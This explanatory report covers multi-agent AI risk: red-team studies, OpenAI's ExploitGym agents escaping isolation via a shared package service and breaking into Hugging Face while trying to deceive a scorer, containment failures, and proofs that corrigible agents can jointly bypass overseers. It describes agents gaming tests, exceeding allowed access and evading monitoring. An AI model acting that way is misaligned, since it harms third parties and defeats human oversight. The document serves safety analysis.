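Anthropic ran a similar test with newer models, using groups of four agents that chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and the other models' groups 17% to 36%. Random choice would give 50%, so even after discussion, most models' groups usually chose the option that the shared facts misleadingly favoured. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

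Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better. Li and colleagues earlier found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model performed. They tested older models from other companies, so both findings may be correct.

Simply making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would also make it easier for false claims to spread. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, one planted falsehood spread through whole teams because the agents accepted it too readily. The rest of the group may not be able to tell whether a dissenter has the decisive fact or a false claim unless someone checks it or knows how reliable each agent has been.

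### Six agents in live use

Most of these experiments used closed tasks and a single model at a time. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) instead gave six agents email accounts and access to Discord, a group chat service, and let twenty AI researchers try to break them for two weeks. Four agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, lasting memory and an owner. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

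The study describes eleven cases of failure or risky behaviour and five in which the agents did not behave as the testers had expected. Most of the failures needed only one agent and a persuasive person. For example, one agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Humans prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because the software's scheduling functions were faulty.

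A few failures did require more than one agent. An owner once shut down an agent called Flux because it seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another, Ash, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop by telling both agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The exchange went on for at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as a dozen attempts in Kim and colleagues' comparison of teams, but it is more worrying that neither agent had a reason to stop. They invented a joint project, and Flux set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

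In an earlier attempt, Flux mistook its own messages in the shared channel for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did not step in, and Flux sorted it out after about six minutes.

In a more serious case, a tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The tester could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which could have let the tester control that agent too.

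Agreement between agents could also give them false confidence. A tester emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both rightly refused to believe it, and each took the other's refusal as confirmation. But both had checked the story by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled, so the second agent's check added little evidence.

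Contact between the agents sometimes made them safer. When a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned that the researcher was testing them both with the same series of requests. Mira then decided to refuse such requests from the researcher. Nobody had told the agents to discuss her requests, or told Ash to pass on the constitution.

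## The Hugging Face intrusion: test agents that were meant to be isolated

The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* had email and a shared chat server, so the researchers expected them to meet. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test designed to prevent contact between agents. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

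OpenAI owned the models, the test and the computers it ran on, so the test was a planned system. The plan relied on the agents being independent of one another, but they were not.

### Separate runs and a shared service

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular software weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it uses such tests to find out what a model could do before deciding what safeguards the model needs. Each run was supposed to have its own sealed-off computing environment. From 7 July, researchers launched tens of thousands of runs, some lasting several days. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent.

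Test agents are isolated partly to stop them copying each other's answers, since a thousand attempts count as a thousand separate measurements only if no agent copies another. Isolation also limits damage, because agents can't use each other's discoveries.

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the second purpose. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. A single agent makes all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 0.12%. If the agents can pool their discoveries, it is enough for somebody to make each one, and the probability becomes

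(1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰)³

which is more than 99.99%. No agent has become more capable, but a forecast that multiplied the three probabilities for each agent would be wrong by a factor of more than 800.

The runs shared an internal service for downloading software packages, which OpenAI had provided so that the agents would not need the internet. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

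### From a request for help to a break-in

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

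A division of labour soon developed. An agent with a large remaining budget took over the first agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also adopted conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared resources, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. These conventions did not always work. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

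| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents using the package service to communicate, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity overloads the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
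| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
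| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with some internal data. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that an unexpected external process ended these runs than that the agents had used up their budgets. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

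OpenAI alerted Hugging Face eight days after the first break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found some credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack.

Later runs were not isolated from earlier ones either. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

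### The scorer that the agents imagined

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face to look for data that might show how the scorer worked.

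OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the effort did not raise their scores.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
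|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or equipment that others could also use | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A language model assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. But Hugging Face's staff reached a similar view. One of the employees who wrote the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

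The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

### Why so many agents joined at once

On 11 July, after an agent showed it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The investigators counted 533 agents active on the message board in that period.

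A forecaster who had seen the 20% figure and treated each agent's decision as independent would have predicted 107 participants among the 533 agents, give or take about 9. Under those assumptions, the probability of 480 or more would be less than one in 10²⁶⁵.

It might seem that the forecaster's only mistake was to use an outdated probability. But even the correct long-run average would not have helped. Suppose that in nine tests out of ten nobody finds a way in and 20% of the agents take part in the early attempts, while in the tenth somebody succeeds and 90% join. An agent's average probability of taking part is then

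0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

Treating the agents as independent now gives a forecast of 144 participants and a probability of less than one in 10¹¹⁵ that more than 400 will take part. In this example, more than 400 take part in one test out of ten. Adding more agents would not average out the risk, just as a third pump hardly helped when all of them could fail from a shared cause.

The agents' behaviour had several common causes. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model, and copies of one model tend to make similar choices. They had also run into the same obstacle. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Because the agents had read the same paper, they shared a mistaken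 belief about the scorer. Finally, each newcomer to the board could see hundreds of other agents already at work.

Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, yet OpenAI's models left only 22% of tasks unsolved. Both figures could be right if the models passed some tasks in an unintended way, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected.

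### Influence or selection

The group may have made its members behave worse. Anderson favours this reading, pointing to agents that justified the attack by what their peers were doing. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents also gave up their own chances of success for the group by agreeing to experiments that were likely to end their runs. When one tried to delay, another urged it to keep its commitment because the result would "save hundreds".

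Alternatively, the agents that found the message board may already have been inclined to cheat. Anderson acknowledges this possibility, since agents rarely found the board unless they were already looking for a way around their task. The 1,200 agents on it were at most 6% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Its research model had already learned during training to probe its surroundings for shortcuts, because doing so was sometimes rewarded.

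Selection can explain which agents were on the board, but not why hundreds of them switched to attacking another company within a few hours. They may have responded to peer pressure, or they may have received the same useful information at the same time. In the second case, once one agent had shown that the attack worked, each of the others could have decided for itself that it was worth trying. The motives in the sample fit this explanation better, since almost all the agents wanted to know about the scorer and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. An experimenter could test the two explanations by giving agents the same information with and without signs that others were acting on it. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the research model.

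Contact between agents could also restrain them, as it had when Doug warned Mira about a tester. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but first asked the group for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an official tool. It believes that agents generalised from this training and began to improvise channels when they lacked the tool. According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work under a coordinator made them more likely to defer to other agents. This would help explain why they accepted assignments from unfamiliar agents with different tasks.

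OpenAI's supporting evidence comes from one of the research model's training runs, in which the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. That pattern fits the explanation but does not show which part of the training was responsible. To establish that, OpenAI would have to compare the model with one trained in the same way but without the collaboration tool. Anderson notes that the UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in Anthropic's Mythos 5, copies of which used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

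### Missing safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's products, the products' standing instructions, or the second model that reviews risky actions. Anderson adds that OpenAI had switched off monitoring systems for these tests. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

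In a preliminary experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that its product software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to tamper with infrastructure during ExploitGym. But this doesn't necessarily make a group of agents 100 times safer. If 1 agent in 100 would tamper without these safeguards, about two in a test of 20,000 would still tamper with them, and those two may be enough to make the group unsafe if they can communicate with the others.

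People at OpenAI had seen warning signs before the attack, so the missing safeguards do not fully explain why it went unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault in one component, repaired that component and restarted the tests. The agents had the same unsolvable tasks and still tended to look for one another, and they had a new message board within about a day.

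The investigation had limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their first sets of records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, though the final set covered more than 90%.

The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' goals.

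### Changes at OpenAI and later incidents

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed the package service from its test environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. High-risk runs must now use stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, so that a failure in one layer does not expose everything else. OpenAI also plans to train agents to be more resistant to unverified messages from other agents.

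OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to its training and test runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is only weak evidence that the system will catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this one.

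Anthropic's tests also failed to keep agents contained. Hindustan Times reports that the company disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models had mistakenly been connected to the internet during security tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Containment failed in these tests because the models already had internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents first got around the separation between their own runs.

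The same article says the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Such a count can rise because agents misbehave more often, more people use them, or more people report what they see.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a separate event from a few weeks earlier. After losing its working context, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads. If so, training agents to distrust one kind of message had an unexpected side effect, and OpenAI will need to check for others as it trains agents to be warier of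 one another.

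## Why the whole is hard to predict when every part is known

OpenAI designed the test and trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face while taking it, yet did not foresee what the agents would do together. Better monitoring would have helped, but some systems are hard to forecast even for an observer who knows every rule exactly. This can be true of two programs learning to play rock, paper, scissors against each other.

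### Learning to play rock, paper, scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who each start with some mixture of the three moves and gradually adjust it. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1. Let xᵢ be the share of the time that the first player chooses move i, uᵢ the expected payoff of that move against the second player's current mixture, and ū the first player's average payoff. Then

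rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Each player thus shifts towards moves that do better than its own average payoff and away from the others. The rule involves no chance, because it describes players who adjust so slowly that luck in individual rounds averages out.

Suppose the second player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then wins half its rounds and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25, while rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. The first player shifts towards paper, which makes scissors more profitable for the second player. Once the second player shifts towards scissors, the first would do better with rock, so each player's shift keeps changing the other's best move.

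At equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, but these learners never converge on that mixture. In the ordinary game, where a tie pays nothing, their mixtures circle the equilibrium in a regular pattern. Chaos appears when a tie pays something, say ε to the first player and −ε to the second. Sato and colleagues give the example of two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport, and if both broadcasters show the same kind of programme, the one with the better production gains viewers.

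On a chaotic path, a tiny error in the starting point grows exponentially:

error at time t ≈ starting error × e^(λt)

For ε = 0.5, the researchers measured values of λ up to about 0.062. At that value, the error doubles every 11 units of the model's time. A forecaster who knew the starting mixtures to within one part in a million would misjudge a move's share by about a tenth after about 190 units. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 110 units.

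Not every starting point leads to chaos. In one set of simulations with ε = 0.5, the path was chaotic when the first player began by choosing paper 4% of the time and regular when that player began at 5%. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that one generally cannot tell in advance whether a given start will lead to chaos.

More sophisticated players may be no easier to predict. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, a rival that can extrapolate the pattern will exploit it. Sato and colleagues therefore conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, since in both cases neither player has a pattern the other can exploit.

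### Games with many moves

Four numbers describe the two players' mixtures in rock, paper, scissors. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 moves each, which takes 98 numbers, and drew the payoffs at random. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each step:

new Qᵢ = (1 − α) × old Qᵢ + expected payoff of move i

The player then chooses move i with probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). Here α sets how fast the player forgets, and β sets how strongly it favours moves with high scores. With α = 0, the player forgets nothing, and the rule corresponds to the one in rock, paper, scissors.

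Players' strategies mostly settled when the players had short memories and one player's gain was roughly the other's loss. When players had long memories and unrelated payoffs, their strategies usually kept changing, either in a repeating cycle or chaotically. Total payoffs in the chaotic games stayed calm for a while and then fluctuated sharply, much as volatility comes in bursts in financial markets. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't show that this kind of learning causes market volatility.

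Many of these chaotic paths were also high-dimensional, meaning that many independent quantities varied at once. A forecaster who ignores the rules and looks for a past moment when the system was in nearly the same state is therefore unlikely to find one. If each quantity must match to within a tenth of its range, two quantities require about 100 observations, but twenty require about 10²⁰, which would take about three trillion years at one observation a second. The players have the same difficulty predicting each other, so Galla and Farmer suspect that no learning method would settle in some games.

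Adding players seems to make learning less likely to settle. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that in games with very many moves, the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos can also occur in small games, between two players with only two moves each.

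These results depend on particular learning rules, and real players may change how they learn as they play. Galla and Farmer note that laboratory experiments with people suggest values of α and β near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few moves.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

A forecaster can try to avoid the problem by assuming that the agents have already reached an equilibrium. That assumption gave an exact answer for the 4,000 drivers in Braess's network. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose between moves at random. But in 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding one is, in general, computationally hard.

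They showed that the problem is "PPAD-complete", which means it is as hard as any in a class of problems that certainly have a solution but may require an extremely long search. The standard example is a maze of one-way corridors in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit. The starting room has an exit but no entrance. Anyone who follows the corridors must eventually reach a dead end, because there are finitely many rooms and returning to an earlier one would require an entrance it doesn't have. But a short computer program can describe a maze with 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, and walking through all of them at a billion rooms a second would take about 40 trillion years.

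Daskalakis and his colleagues showed how to turn any such maze into a game whose equilibrium gives the location of a dead end. A fast general method for finding equilibria would therefore also find a dead end quickly in any of these mazes. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, although nobody has proved that it doesn't.

The first proof covered games with four players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extends the result to two. In an approximate equilibrium, a player could still gain slightly by switching strategies. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding an approximate equilibrium is just as hard as finding an exact one if the permitted gain shrinks as the game grows.

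The result also limits what the agents can do, because their learning is a computation that a forecaster could simulate. If some learning method quickly reached equilibrium in every game, simulating it would be a fast way to find equilibria. Assuming there is no fast way, agents using any learning method must take impractically long to reach equilibrium in some games. In those games, a forecaster who assumes equilibrium may be describing a state that the agents will never reach. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria is relevant to debates about free markets should think the difficulty of finding them is relevant too.

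An equilibrium that is easy to calculate can still be a bad forecast. Efficient methods can calculate an equilibrium for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The version of rock, paper, scissors above is such a game, yet the learning players do not settle at its equilibrium.

### When forecasts still work

A chaotic path can have a predictable average. In that game, every path on which both players use all three moves has the same long-run average payoff as the equilibrium. Under the learning rule, if a move kept earning more than the player's average, its share would keep growing, but a share cannot exceed 1. The share of a move that kept earning less would shrink towards zero, which does not happen in this game. All three moves must therefore earn the same over time, as they do at equilibrium.

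With ε = 0.5, the first player earns about 0.17 a round in the long run. Payoffs at any moment differ more from the average than they do at equilibrium, so a firm with small reserves could go bankrupt before its good periods made up for the bad ones. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiments, too, the average profit gain was fairly stable across thousands of combinations of settings.

Some kinds of game do settle. Drivers choosing routes reach an equilibrium if they switch one at a time, but large simultaneous reactions can prevent this. If every driver moves to whichever of two roads was faster yesterday, that road will be slower today, and tomorrow they will all move back. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* notes that even a choice between two congested resources becomes chaotic if the participants forget nothing and react strongly enough. Forgetting can make the system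 predictable again, though it may then alternate endlessly between two states. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that mistakes can also suppress chaos and lead the players to equilibrium.

Worst cases may also be rare in practice. The proof that equilibria are hard to find uses specially built games whose equilibria simulate a computer circuit gate by gate, and few real markets are likely to resemble such games. Galla and Farmer's results are harder to dismiss for this reason because they concern typical random games, but real payoffs are not random. The delay on a road, for instance, depends on how many cars use it, and this structure makes it possible to bound the price of anarchy without calculating the equilibrium.

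### Accepting correction, alone and in a group

Engineers can sometimes avoid forecasting a system's detailed behaviour by relying on compositional properties, which the whole is guaranteed to have if every part has them. For example, if no part of a machine contains lead, neither does the machine. Corrigibility, AI researchers' term for accepting human correction, is not compositional, though it would be very useful if it were. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a system made up of corrigible agents is not guaranteed to be corrigible.

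In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount u, which the human knows and the agent does not. The agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human tends to approve good actions but makes mistakes, and approves with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

A larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. An agent accepts correction if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either alternative, which is true exactly when

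−σ²/(2β) ≤ μ ≤ σ²/(2β)

The agent has more reason to ask when it is more uncertain, and less when the human is more error-prone. With σ = β = 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

The two-agent version adds several assumptions:

- Both agents answer to the same human, and any outcome is worth the same to all three, though the agents may disagree about how much.
- Each agent knows the other's beliefs, and neither changes its own.
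- The agents choose at the same moment and cannot communicate.
- The value of both acting depends only on what each action would be worth alone.

Suppose each agent controls an advertising campaign and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = β = 1. Because 0.48 is below 0.5, each would wait for approval if the other were off. The table gives agent 1's expected payoff first and agent 2's second:

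| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Neither gains by going back to waiting, so both launch their campaigns without asking, although both would have higher expected payoffs if they both waited. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random.

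Waiting is harmful because it lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. A manager who never made mistakes would run that campaign alone only when that was the best option, so waiting could never do harm.

The single-agent condition shows why the other agent makes such a difference. If agent 2 is going to act anyway, agent 1's campaign adds

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

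Agent 1 expects this to be worth 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. If its uncertainties about the two campaigns are independent, the variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. It would wait only if the expected value were at most half the variance, or 0.16, so it acts. Compared with running alone, its expected gain from acting has fallen by a fifth, but the variance, which made asking worthwhile, has fallen by about two thirds.

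If the campaigns had separate budgets and their values added up, each would add the same amount whatever the other agent did. Agrawal and colleagues show that accepting correction is then compositional for any number of agents. A small departure from these conditions can break the guarantee. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if the other agent were off. If the other acted, the bonus would raise the expected value to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, and the agent would not wait.

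Communication might sometimes solve the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither switches off, a system should wait only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait. Both prefer the outcome in which both wait, so a believable promise to wait could be enough. A promise would not be enough in the advertising example, because agent 1 would still gain by breaking it.

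The proof rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often real groups would bypass their overseers. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining values, but they left those results for a longer version of the paper. Language-model agents also may not weigh expected payoffs the way the model assumes.

Groups can also be harder to monitor than their members. Anderson cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the pattern.

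### Evidence from 3,000 runs without a failure

An owner who cannot predict a system from its parts can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it runs 3,000 times without failing. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, such a record has probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

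The test therefore bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. When no run fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 1 in a million would take three million runs. A service that performs a million tasks a day could meet the 1-in-1,000 bound and still fail almost 1,000 times a day.

Runs that share a cause of failure provide much less evidence than independent runs. Suppose the 3,000 runs come in 30 batches of 100, and the agents in a batch all fail or all succeed together. The owner then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. If a trigger makes every agent fail in one batch out of 20, the test has a 21% chance of missing it (0.95³⁰). The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion came close to all failing together, since over 90% of those active joined the attack.

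Anderson suggests that such a trigger could sit in something many agents use, such as a company's shared code repository, or that bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent. He cites a 2026 study that found spread between agents easy to mitigate at present.

The bound also assumes that p stays the same, which may not be true if the agents learn. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, for example, needed time to collude with a new partner. Thousands of short runs would have sampled only the more competitive early period, and adding more would have narrowed the bound without revealing the later collusion.

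A changing population weakens the bound further. Ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs of different kinds. If a test divides 3,000 runs evenly among them, each pair gets about 67, and the bound for any one pair is about 4.4%. Adding an eleventh kind creates ten untested pairs.

Even without newcomers, the mix of agents can shift. Suppose two kinds of agent fail 5% of the time when they meet, but they meet in only 1 test run in 100, and nothing else fails. The overall failure rate is then 0.05%, and the test has a 22% chance of recording no failures. If both kinds become popular and their meetings grow to half of all encounters, the failure rate rises to 2.5%, which is 25 times the bound from the test, although neither kind of agent has changed.

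## Testing and controlling agents that have many owners

A company that owns every agent in a system can hold most of them fixed while it tests the rest. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be no one who can do this. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has written a guide to each situation with support from the Australian government.

### Staged testing under one owner

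*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one organisation configures and deploys all the agents. The agents may still fit together badly, because departments tend to automate their own work separately. In one example, a personnel agent processes a new employee, an IT agent sets up the employee's accounts, and a finance agent arranges the pay. The table lists the paper's six failure modes, with invented illustrations from such an office.

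| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads, and other agents reinforce it | The personnel agent records the wrong start date, and the finance agent pays wages from that date |
| Communication failure | Agents misread or lose information, or get stuck in a loop | The IT agent asks which office the employee will use, gets an unclear answer and keeps asking |
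| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | All three agents misread the same clause in an unusual contract |
| Conformity bias | Agents endorse one another's errors instead of checking independently | The finance agent doubts the salary but accepts it because the other two have |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes a wrong assumption about what another knows or wants | The personnel agent assumes the IT agent knows that the employee is a temporary contractor |
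| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own objective, and the organisation does worse | The IT agent delays opening accounts to save on licences, so the company pays someone who cannot work |

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the organisation's exposure to harm. Testers start with simulations and move towards real use. Along the way they study records of the agents' behaviour, compare the results with suitable baselines, and try to provoke failures deliberately, which security specialists call red teaming. For the office agents, the stages might be:

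1. The agents process invented employees in a copy of the company's systems.
2. They process real employees, but a person checks their output and makes the entries.
3. They make the entries themselves for one department, with limits on pay and access.
4. They take on the other departments one at a time.

A small pilot cannot establish high reliability. If the agents process 60 new employees without a mistake, their true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. Reid and colleagues therefore emphasise validity, which includes whether a test measures what it is supposed to, gives consistent results and matches what happens in real use. They advise combining several methods and checking whether the results agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a weakness, as they could if a company used one language model to play the employees, run the agents and mark the results.

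The guide covers how failures arise and how likely they are, but leaves each organisation to judge how severe they are and how to deal with them. It also focuses more on unreliable agents than deceptive ones, because in mid-2025 incompetence was the greater risk for most organisations. A year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to deceive a scorer. Testers now also have to ask whether agents would behave differently if they did not suspect a test.

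### The number of combinations

Suppose 50 kinds of agent can meet in a market. They form

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs

50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples

These figures leave out interactions between agents of the same kind, which can also fail. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, so testing every pair to that standard would take about 3.7 million runs, and testing every triple would take about 59 million.

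The results also go out of date. When one developer updates its agent, 49 pairs and 1,176 triples need new tests. If all 50 developers update once a month, the triples alone need 58,800 tests each month, three times the full set, because each triple must be retested each time one of its three members changes.

Testers can save effort by putting ten kinds of agent into each run, which covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. In principle, a few dozen runs could cover every pair. But each pair would meet only once or twice, and if a run failed, the testers would still have to find out which agents caused it.

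Testers can also concentrate on common encounters. If ten kinds of agent account for 90% of the activity and agents meet at random, testing those ten against one another and against copies of themselves covers 81% of encounters between two agents. In a market with a million such encounters a day, 190,000 would still involve untested pairings.

A few guarantees hold without testing the agents together. If each of 50 agents has a bank account that blocks spending above £1,000, together they cannot spend more than £50,000, however they interact. This compositional guarantee limits only direct spending, so the agents could still sign a bad contract or delete a customer's data.

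### What changes across organisational boundaries

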